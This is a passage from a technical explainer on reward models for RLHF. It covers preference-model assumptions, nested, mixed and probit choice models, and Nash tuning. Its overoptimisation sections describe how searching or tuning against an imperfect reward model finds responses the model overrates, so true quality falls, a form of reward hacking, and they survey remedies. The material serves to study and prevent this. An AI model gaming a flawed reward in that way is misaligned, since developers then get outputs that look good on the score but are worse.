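| The flawed copy loses to A by more than implied | Shared features cancel and the error decides the choice, as on Arena |
| The flawed copy loses to A by less than implied | Raters miss the error when the texts are nearly the same |

If the first test finds no shift, the developer can rule out anything close to a full red-bus split for these prompts and raters. Detecting a shift of 0.1, the size the four model judges showed, would probably take about eight times as many ratings.

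## Scoring responses unlike those that were compared

Even if raters satisfy IIA exactly and one score per response explains all their choices, a reward model can still be wrong about most of the response space. For example, suppose the sampling policy answers a question about a medicine with up to three warnings about side effects, and raters prefer more warnings. Reward models A and B both fit the raters' choices perfectly.

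| Warnings in the answer | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | −4 |

Models A and B predict the same probabilities for every choice set that raters saw. But when an answer with ten warnings is compared with one with three, A predicts a 99.9% chance that the answer with ten wins, and B predicts 0.1%. Both models satisfy IIA, so we can't use the assumption to choose between them, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. McFadden's theorem and the recovery guarantee from Pukdee and colleagues don't cover responses unlike those in the data.

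The network extrapolates outside the data, and its design and what it learned from other text determine whether it ends up closer to A or to B. The error does no harm as long as the language model writes answers with three warnings or fewer, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the scores to look for better answers.

### How a search finds the errors

The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 is odd in some way, such as having ten warnings. In 10,000 choice sets of four, about 40 such responses would appear. If they were all odd in the same way, 40 might be enough to learn from. If they were as good as the others in their sets, each would win a quarter of the time, and the chance that all 40 would lose is only about 1 in 100,000.

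But the odd responses might belong to a hundred unrelated kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The data would then contain an average of 0.4 examples of each kind, and about two-thirds of the kinds wouldn't appear. A best-of-1,000 search would still include at least one odd response 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). If the reward model overrated every kind, odd responses would make up 0.1% of the data but 63% of the output. If it overrated only ten of the hundred kinds, those ten would make up about 10% of the output.

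There is an exact formula for how far best-of-n moves from the sampling policy. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Ignoring ties, the search makes that response nu^(n−1) times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that the search keeps:

divergence = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n,

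because log u averages −1/n over those responses. With natural logarithms the units are nats. The divergence is 0.64 nats for the best of four, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. It depends only on n, so a search with an accurate reward model and a search with a bad one move equally far from the policy.

Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. Tuning has no such limit, since each step starts from the language model that the previous step produced. A kind of response that at first appears once in a million samples can become common after enough steps.

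### The overoptimisation curves

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then searched for responses that a small model scored highly, or tuned a language model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model.

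The gold score at first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

tuning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

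The gold model gave each response one fixed score, and the response with the higher score always won, so neither disagreement among raters nor a third option could have contributed to the overoptimisation. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even when IIA holds and one score per response fits the comparisons.

Gao and colleagues separate two causes of the gap between predicted and true scores. Even on familiar text, a reward model makes random errors, so picking the highest-scoring response favours those whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors vary as much as the true scores, and both are normally distributed, only half of the apparent gain is real. But the true score would still keep rising with the predicted one. They therefore attribute the eventual fall in true score mainly to extrapolation, and give the example of a reward model that has learned that longer answers are always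 better.

More comparisons and larger reward models both reduced the damage, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The same pattern appears in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the tuning curve to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

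### How far the data can support a search

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by assuming that generalisation is impossible. Every response has an independent true score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. Comparisons give no information about a response that isn't in them, so the best guess for its score is still the average.

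M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The most a language model can gain is therefore about what it would get by picking the best of those. If it may also move at most K nats from the sampling policy, then

average gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit grows very slowly with the data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A divergence larger than that brings no further gain in this setting, and in practice it risks overoptimisation.

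To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80% for one in √M. This is strong evidence for diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root in √(log M).

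The theory describes the results better than its assumptions suggest it should. None of the test responses had been compared with anything, so every gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through p. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their results don't show what would happen with more comparisons for the same prompts.

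### Accuracy on responses from a new policy

A more direct measurement is how often the reward model correctly ranks pairs of responses written by a different language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training responses and the tuned model's responses.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which reward model accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. This change is artificial because tuned language models seldom write random words. The survey also cites a more realistic test, in which reward models derived from DPO lost up to 7% of their accuracy on responses from another language model, more than ordinary reward models lost.

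The clearest recent test that separates responses by source comes from a related problem, predicting whether an AI agent would succeed at a task from a record of its actions. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected runs from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, trained a network on each combination of the three, and tested each network on new tasks. The table gives the chance that the network scores a successful run above a failed one, averaged over the combinations.

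| Training runs come from | Test on a model in the training data | Test on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 86% | 79% |
| Two models | 87% | 84% |
| All three models | 87% | |

Adding a second source halved the loss, but it also added data. Unlike a typical reward model, the network learned from outcomes rather than comparisons, and it received a few labelled runs of each test task before scoring the rest, which should make a new source easier to handle.

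Tuning produces a harder kind of new source, because it changes the responses in whatever direction raises the score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows the effect in a toy problem where each response is a point in a square. The reward model ranks pairs of points accurately when they come from the original policy. As tuning moves the policy away, the reward model's accuracy quickly falls, and the true reward rises and then drops. The paper's experiments with language models report win rates instead of the reward model's accuracy.

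*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides good evidence that a reward can stay accurate while the policy changes. A judge rewarded a small Qwen model according to how likely its answers were to be correct, and the researchers checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy over 100 steps of tuning. However, the judge hadn't learned its scores from comparisons, the questions had right answers, and 100 steps is a short run.

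New prompts can also cause problems. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran their search on prompts from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model. With one published method for making reward models more robust, the true score fell as n rose towards 405. Reward models that also learned to predict separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity did better.

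### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu and colleagues work out when comparisons are enough to choose a good policy. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of d known features, φ(y). Let Σ be the average of

(φ(y) − φ(z))(φ(y) − φ(z))ᵀ

over the compared pairs y and z. This matrix records how much the pairs differ in each feature or combination of features. The coverage of a policy π depends on

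c(π) = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (average features of π's responses − v)‖,

where v is a reference point, such as the features of a typical response, and λ is a small constant. The number is large if the policy's responses differ from the reference in ways that the compared pairs seldom did. The coverage condition is that c is not too large for the best policy.

This condition isn't enough for the ordinary fit. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses where choosing the response with the highest fitted score falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The best response can be well covered while a poor response, compared very rarely, gets a high score by luck.

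Their remedy is pessimism. They take all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data, judge each policy by the least favourable of them, and choose the policy that does best on this test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × c(best policy),

where n is the number of comparisons. Only the best policy now needs good coverage. If the best policy is poorly covered, the method still does nearly as well as any policy that the data do cover. The price is that it may pass over an excellent response because nothing like it was in the data.

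Suppose 99% of compared pairs differ by one example and the other 1% differ by 100 words. The fitted score rises by 1 for each example and by 0.3 for each 100 words. If the statistical error (the constant times the square root) is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for an extra example and 5 for an extra 1,000 words. The ordinary fit gives the extra words 3 points and the extra example 1. Subtracting the penalties gives pessimistic scores of −2 for the words and 0.95 for the example.

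For rankings of K responses, Σ averages over every pair in each list, and the same coverage condition applies. If all the responses come from one policy, this average is the same for lists of nine as for pairs. Longer lists provide more data about the differences that the policy produces, but they widen the range of those differences only by including more of its rare responses.

Pessimism protects only against uncertainty that the chosen features can represent. If the network's only feature is the number of warnings, comparisons of answers with up to three warnings determine its weight precisely, so even the pessimistic score of a ten-warning answer will be high. If the features also include the number of warnings beyond three, that number is zero in every compared answer, so the comparisons give no information about its weight. The penalty for a ten-warning answer then becomes very large,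 and the method avoids that answer.

### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to stay near the sampling policy, and Zhu and colleagues see the usual drift penalty as a rough form of pessimism. Suppose the reward model scores a kind of response 7 points above the rest when it is actually worse, and the policy writes it once in 1,000 responses before tuning. Tuning raises its share to 52% with a penalty coefficient of 1, but only to 3% with a coefficient of 2. The stronger penalty also limits real improvements. It multiplies the odds of a response that deserves a 2-point lead by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

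In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the language model moved from its starting point, but didn't improve the true score at a given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old comparisons. As tuning proceeds, they refit the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current language model is more likely to write. On a summarisation task, two such refits raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%. In a separate single-run test, the rate rose from 60% to 72%, but measuring the drift penalty from a more recent version of the model was enough to reach 67.5% without any refitting. The weighting was also very mild, as a pair that had become 10^43 times less likely kept about 90% of its weight.

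Reweighting can change which compromise a limited network makes, as changing how often each pair appears does when no single score fits, but it can't add information about a kind of response that nobody compared. If the data contain no answers with more than three warnings, every set of weights leaves models A and B tied.

Fresh comparisons do supply that information. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd log k to the final score, so the second round would add 0.69βd and the fourth only 0.29βd. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a small language model and a simulated rater, collecting comparisons for 1,000 prompts each time. After one round, the true score became negative once the language model had moved about 200 nats, twenty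 times as far as choosing the best of 60,000 responses would move it. After four rounds, the true score was still positive at that distance for the methods that restarted from the original language model each time. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

Training the reward model on comparisons from every round worked best. Most of that advantage probably came from having more data, since a sample drawn from all rounds but the same size as the latest one did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Restarting the language model from its original state in each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model, because a model that had learned to exploit an earlier reward model often failed to recover, even when trained with a better one.

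*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores. Models A and B give the ten-warning answer scores of 10 and −4. Their average is 3, the same as for an answer with three warnings, so a search using the average would rate the two answers equally. A search using the lower score would reject the ten-warning answer. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little to using the latest one. By the fourth round, taking the minimum did nearly as well as pooling all the data, but only with larger reward models. An ensemble doesn't help when all its members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which is likely if they share an architecture and data.

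A developer can try to fill the gaps before tuning begins by sampling responses more broadly. If a second language model writes ten-warning answers 5% of the time and supplies a quarter of the 40,000 responses in the earlier example, these answers appear about 530 times instead of 40. Zhu and colleagues suggest also choosing pairs whose differences are poorly covered so far. Even a wide mix can't include every odd response that tuning will favour, so the developer still needs fresh comparisons after each stretch of tuning, with the drift penalty limiting the damage in between.

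### Telling extrapolation from a failure of IIA

The usual check on a reward model is to set aside a random tenth of the comparisons and measure accuracy on them. Those pairs come from the same language models as the training data, so the check can't reveal poor extrapolation, and models A and B would get the same score.

A developer with responses from several language models should also hold out all the responses from one of them and from any models related to it, because related models write alike. Every test should use new prompts, so that the effects of unfamiliar prompts don't get confused with those of unfamiliar responses. Three tests of a reward model trained on pairs then separate the possible causes.

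| Test | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| Pairs from familiar sources | Too little data, a limited network, or preferences that no single score fits |
| Lists of three from familiar sources, when familiar pairs go well | A failure of IIA |
| Pairs from the held-out source, when familiar pairs go well | Poor extrapolation |

For the lists, the developer compares how often raters pick each response with the probability the logit formula gives it. Accuracy alone would miss many failures of IIA, because the raters' favourite response can stay the same while the odds between responses change.

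Responses from a held-out source may be harder to tell apart, so a low score on them doesn't prove that the reward model extrapolates badly. In the study by Gill and colleagues, the network trained on Qwen and GPT runs scored 88% on those two sources and 80% on DeepSeek's. But a network trained on all three scored only 84% on DeepSeek's runs, so about half of the gap would have remained even if the first network had trained on that source. A fair test compares the reward model with a second one that has trained on the held-out source, using the same total number of comparisons.

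An ordinary language model also hasn't learned to score highly on this reward model, so the last test should use responses selected by a search. The developer runs best-of-1,000 on new prompts and asks raters to compare each winner with an ordinary response from the same policy. The winners will be worse than their scores predict, because picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates by chance. If raters choose the winners less than half the time, chance errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the search has probably reached responses that the comparisons don't cover.

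## Models that drop the assumption

If raters' choices fail a test of IIA or of the product rule, a developer can keep the Bradley–Terry model and accept the error, or fit a model that allows for such violations. Economists have used such models since the 1970s, and researchers are now adapting them to language models. Each accounts for a particular kind of violation, and most need data that ordinary preference datasets don't contain.

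### Nested logit

The nested logit in the bus example had a parameter σ for how similar the options in a nest are. It is simpler to write λ for 1 − σ, which is 1 for unrelated options and approaches 0 for identical ones. Suppose raters choose from a list of m detailed answers, each with score a, and one brief answer with score b. If the detailed answers share a nest,

log odds that a detailed answer wins = a − b + λ ln m.

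When λ = 1, this is the ordinary logit, and every extra copy improves the detailed answers' chances. This effect disappears as λ approaches 0.

In the earlier population, 60% of raters prefer detailed answers, no matter how many are on the list. With two detailed answers and one brief one, the log odds of choosing a detailed answer are therefore 0.41, and a developer can reproduce this value with any λ.

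| λ | Fitted a − b | Predicted chance that a detailed answer wins a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 51% |
| Near 0 | 0.41 | 60% |

To find out which row is right, the developer needs choice sets with different numbers of similar responses, not more lists of the same kind. Pairs, or lists with three detailed answers, will settle it because detailed answers win 60% of those too, which is possible only if λ is near 0.

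If all the data are pairs, the nest does much less. For two responses from different nests, λ drops out and the model is Bradley–Terry. For two from the same nest,

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))/λ)),

so the nest only multiplies the score gap by 1/λ. To estimate λ, the developer has to learn the gap from other comparisons, such as those of each response with an outsider. Noise that varies from prompt to prompt raises the same problem, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows.

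The developer also has to choose the nests, and Domanski and von Haefen (2010), in *Estimation and Welfare Analysis from Mixed Logit Recreation Demand Models*, warn that the results can be sensitive to this choice. IIA still holds inside each nest. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, cite a proof that the number of statistical tests needed to learn the nests from data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

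### A correction for Chatbot Arena

Bakshi and colleagues fitted a nested logit to the Arena votes, with nests for each lab, each generation of models and each model's versions. The nested logit adds six parameters to the usual scores. For each of the three kinds of nest, one parameter adjusts how decisive the votes are and another adjusts how often voters call a tie. An alternative correction uses the similarity of the answers instead of the nests, and needs four to six parameters.

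Both corrections predicted held-out votes better than plain Bradley–Terry and models with hundreds of extra parameters. The improvement was small. On a random fifth of the 2024 votes, the family correction lowered the average loss by about 0.1%, and nearly all of that came from predicting ties. However, the decisiveness parameters alone reduced the error in the log odds between relatives from 9% to 4%.

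Models on the leaderboard moved by an average of only 2.2 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of contests.

To test whether the correction helps with new releases, Bakshi and colleagues estimated it on the 2024 votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 votes. The loss on head-to-head results between relatives fell by 0.00014 per vote, but the interval runs from a rise of 0.0029 to a fall of 0.0017, so the test is inconclusive. Any benefit would also be small, because relatives are typically about half a point apart, and at that distance a multiplier of 1.1 changes the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point.

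Bakshi and colleagues used the nest parameters that fitted their model judges' choices between two answers to predict the same judges' choices among three. For three of the four judges, the predictions were worse than those made with no nests. A developer who wants to predict choices from lists should therefore estimate λ from lists.

### Mixed logit

In its simplest form, a mixed logit divides raters into a few groups with different tastes. Group c makes up a share w(c) of the raters and has its own scores:

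P(i | C) = Σ w(c) × exp(s(i, c)) / Σ exp(s(j, c)),

where the outer sum runs over the groups and the inner one over the options in C. As with the commuters, the population can violate IIA even though each group satisfies it. Three groups can also reproduce a cycle of majorities, which no nested logit can do.

Developers can fit the groups by expectation–maximisation. They start with a guess at each group's scores and use each rater's choices to calculate the chance that the rater belongs to each group. They then refit each group's logit, weighting the raters by those chances, and repeat the calculation and the refit. Domanski and von Haefen used this method to study anglers choosing among 569 Wisconsin lakes, because each refit is an ordinary logit and so let them work with a sample of the lakes. Keeping an eighth of the lakes cut the computing time by about 75% and made the confidence intervals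 51% wider. A reward model's raters choose from the few responses on the screen, so a developer rarely needs to shorten the computation this way.

The harder requirement is knowing which choices came from the same rater. Suppose half of commuters always drive and half always take the bus, and each chooses once between two options. Every pair of options splits evenly, as it would if everyone tossed a coin. If each commuter chose twice, once between the car and the red bus and once between the car and the blue bus, people with fixed tastes would choose the same kind of transport both times, while coin-tossers would do so only half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that training should use comparisons of three responses for this reason. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)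 describes training a separate policy for each group when developers can identify the groups.

If the developer wants one policy for everybody, the natural target is the average of the groups' scores, which the overall percentages don't reveal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) recovers it from panels with one rater of each type. If every type follows the Bradley–Terry model,

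log odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B = number of types × average score gap.

Suppose one type prefers A by 1 point and another prefers B by 2. Both vote for A 9% of the time and for B 24% of the time, which gives log odds of −1. Halving this gives the average gap between A and B, −0.5. The two types disagree the other two-thirds of the time, and the method discards those votes. The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss that reliably leads to the best policy must discard such votes. Since unanimity becomes rarer with every added type, the method is practical only for a few types.

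*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies a more limited mixed logit to DPO, in which only β, the constant that multiplies the score gap, varies. The model averages the predicted chance of winning over β's distribution. Since β is always positive, everyone ranks the responses in the same order. The model allows some choices to be firmer than others but can't represent groups with opposite tastes. It also doesn't prevent vote-splitting, because three responses with equal scores each get a third of the votes whatever β is.

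Imai and colleagues report that their method improved overall performance by 11.2 points over ordinary DPO for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The comparison favoured their method somewhat, because they tried two distributions for β, each with several learning rates, but fixed β at 0.1 for DPO. The method adds a modest amount of computation. One version averages over 16 random values of β at each update, and the other uses a formula.

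### Correlated probit

A correlated probit assumes that the utilities of the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Response i has a mean μ(i), and each pair has a covariance Σ(i, j), which is high when raters who like one response tend to like the other. For a pair,

P(i over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(Σ(i, i) + Σ(j, j) − 2Σ(i, j))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For larger sets there is no simple formula, and software has to approximate the probabilities. With n responses the model has n(n + 3)/2 parameters, which is 44 for eight responses, compared with eight for a logit.

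Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify these parameters. For any three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the covariances are.

Lists of three responses reveal correlations between them. Suppose A and its near-copy have correlation ρ, B is independent of both, and all three have the same mean and variance.

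| ρ | B's share against A alone | B's share against A and its near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| Near 1 | 50% | Near 50% |

To extend this to more responses, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues first show that rankings of any three responses determine their means and covariances, apart from the unit of measurement. If two sets of three share a pair, the difference between the responses in that pair must have the same variance in both sets, which puts the sets in the same unit. Repeating this step puts all the responses in the same unit.

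They also work out how much data this takes. To get every mean and covariance within ε of its true value, their method needs a number of three-way rankings of order

n² / (ε² γ²⁴),

ignoring logarithms, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering in any set of three. No method can do better than order n²/ε², because every pair has to appear in about 1/ε² rankings. Twice as many responses therefore need four times the data. The factor in γ makes the formula useless for planning. Three responses have six possible orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 5 × 10¹⁸.

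Most preference datasets have only one choice set per prompt, so a developer can't estimate a separate covariance for every pair of responses. A network would have to predict the covariances from the text, as it does the scores, and it would again be unclear how far those predictions extend to unfamiliar text.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict the person's choice between two others. They began with artificial data in which the means were equal and the correlations were strong. A probit trained on choices among three items was right 79% of the time, while a logit and a probit trained on pairs were both right about 50% of the time.

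The gains on real data were much smaller. On a dataset in which everyone ranked the same ten kinds of sushi, the probit trained on sets of three reached 68% and the logit 66%. On ratings of jokes and films, the two were within a point of each other, and a probit trained on pairs was up to five points worse. The experiments included no responses from language models.

The correlations made more difference to which items were best offered together. Under the logit, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. Under the probit, it was tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides people, and so suits many who would not choose tuna. Choosing which two drafts a chatbot should offer a user is a similar problem.

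### Why lists of three help one model and harm another

A correlated probit needs the split votes that mislead a logit trained on favourites, because it uses them to infer which responses are similar. Longer lists of responses don't relax IIA unless the model changes too. For example, Tang and Feng derive their loss for choices among several responses from a utility model with independent random terms.

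A developer who is unsure which model to use can ask raters to rank three responses in full. Bradley–Terry training can then use every pair in the ranking, which preserves the majority's preference, and a probit can use the whole ranking. If the developer also collects pairwise comparisons, each rater's favourite of the three is enough for the probit, because the probability of the order A, B, C equals the probability that B beats C in a pair minus the probability that B is the favourite of the three.

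Neither the correlated probit nor the nested logit can represent a cycle. Under both, most raters prefer whichever response has the higher mean or score, so the majorities always follow a single order. For the same reason, neither can fit the ten raters described earlier, who preferred A to B and B to C but split evenly between A and C.

### Scoring two responses together

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. A developer can start with a language model instructed to answer "1" or "2" and train it further on raters' choices. Each pair can have its own probability, so training doesn't have to compromise between pairs, and in the ideal case the predictions don't depend on the sampling policy. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the model will be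 more accurate where it has more comparisons.

A preference model doesn't assume the product rule, but it also makes no prediction about lists of three responses, so it neither assumes IIA nor corrects for its failure. It is also slower. A reward model scores eight responses in eight runs, while comparing every pair with a preference model takes 28, or 56 if each pair is run in both orders to average out the effect of which response comes first.

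Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, bring the cost back to one run per response. Their network gives each response a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, a and b,

log odds of i over j = a(i) b(j) − b(i) a(j).

If b is 1 for every response, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For the ten raters, the values (1, 0) for A, (0, 0.41) for B and (−1, 0) for C give log odds of 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and zero for A over C. These match the votes. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough numbers per response, the formula can fit any set of pairwise odds.

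Their model predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly in tests where Bradley–Terry did no better than chance, and it also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But on the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that a version with four numbers per language model lowered the loss by at most 0.02% and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of language models that were not in its training data. The extra flexibility is worth having only when preferences depart far from a single score and the data cover those departures well.

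### Tuning without a single score

A preference model gives the developer no single number to maximise. One solution is to fix an opponent, such as the original language model, and score each response by its average win rate against it, but the scores then depend on the choice of opponent. Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

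Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two copies of this policy compete, neither side could gain by switching to another policy. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states that the policy therefore has a win rate of at least one half against any other policy that gives one response at a time. Without a drift penalty, this policy is the maximal lottery.

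Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three types of rater and three responses. One type prefers the second response to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Each type is indifferent between the responses in every other pair. If the first type makes up 32.3% of raters and the others 33.8% each, a policy tuned against a reward model always gives the first response. If the first type makes up 34.3%, the tuned policy always gives the second. The Nash policy gives each response roughly a third of the time in both cases, because the preferences form a cycle. With only two responses, the Nash policy also switches completely when the majority does.

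To find such a policy, their Nash-MD method draws one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current policy and the original. Training makes the first response more likely if the preference model gives it more than a one-half chance of winning, and less likely if the chance is below one half, subject to a drift penalty. A policy trained only against itself might keep circling the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that a policy trained against the mixture converges, at least when training can adjust the probability of each response separately.

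In a summarisation experiment, a large language model preferred the best Nash-MD policy's output to that of a conventionally tuned policy 60% of the time. A policy trained only against the original model beat the conventional one 15% of the time, so the choice of training opponent matters a great deal. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully and say the experiment is not meant to show that either approach is better.

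### Discounting similar options

Robotics researchers face the red-bus problem when a robot learns from the paths people choose, because almost every path has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, keep one score per option but divide each option's weight by how crowded its surroundings are:

P(i | C) = [exp(s(i)) / d(i)] / Σ [exp(s(j)) / d(j)].

The crowding d(i) is the sum of i's similarity to every option in C, including itself. Similarity is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. In the bus example, d is 1 for the car and 2 for each bus, so the car's share is 1/2 and each bus's share is 1/4, as they should be.

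Bobu and colleagues tested the new formula by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw two more paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. For this group, the logit predicted 23% and the new formula 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, so the result is strong evidence against the logit but can't show that the new formula is exactly right.

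With only two options, d is the same for both and cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. A developer could therefore train on pairs as usual and apply the discount only when predicting choices from longer lists. Because d cancels for pairs, the formula also can't explain why Arena votes between related models are unusually decisive.

The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the copies. If A and B are equally good and someone adds a garbled near-copy of B that nobody would choose, d(B) doubles and the predicted share of A rises from 50% to 67%. A nested logit avoids this error because a low-scoring copy adds almost nothing to its nest.

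The results with a real robot arm were mixed. Twelve people showed the arm how to carry a mug, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences using several random samples of alternative paths. The new formula gave more consistent answers than the logit when they kept 100 or fewer paths in the task of avoiding a laptop, but less consistent answers when they pooled all twelve demonstrations. The researchers could not check accuracy because they had no record of people's true preferences. They also had to choose in advance which features count towards similarity, as a developer would have to for text.

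### Choosing a model

A developer who trains on pairs and tunes against the scores often has good reason to keep Bradley–Terry. Similar responses can't split votes when only two responses are compared at a time, one score per response makes tuning simple, and the violations on Arena are mostly small. None of the richer models supplies information about kinds of response that nobody compared. The random utility models among them can't reproduce a decoy effect, so a developer who finds a decoy effect should go back to comparing pairs.

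| What the tests show | Data to collect | Model |
|---|---|---|
| No clear violation, or vote-splitting only in longer lists | Pairs, or full rankings split into every pair | Bradley–Terry |
| Vote-splitting, and the developer needs to predict choices from lists | Lists with different numbers of similar responses | Nested logit |
| Unusually decisive choices between related responses | Pairs of relatives, and pairs of each with outsiders | Nested logit, with the nests fixed in advance |
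| Distinct groups of raters | Several choices or rankings from each identified rater | Mixed logit |
| Raters who like one response tend to like certain others | Full rankings of three | Correlated probit |
| Majorities that form a cycle | Every pair in the cycle | Preference model with Nash tuning |
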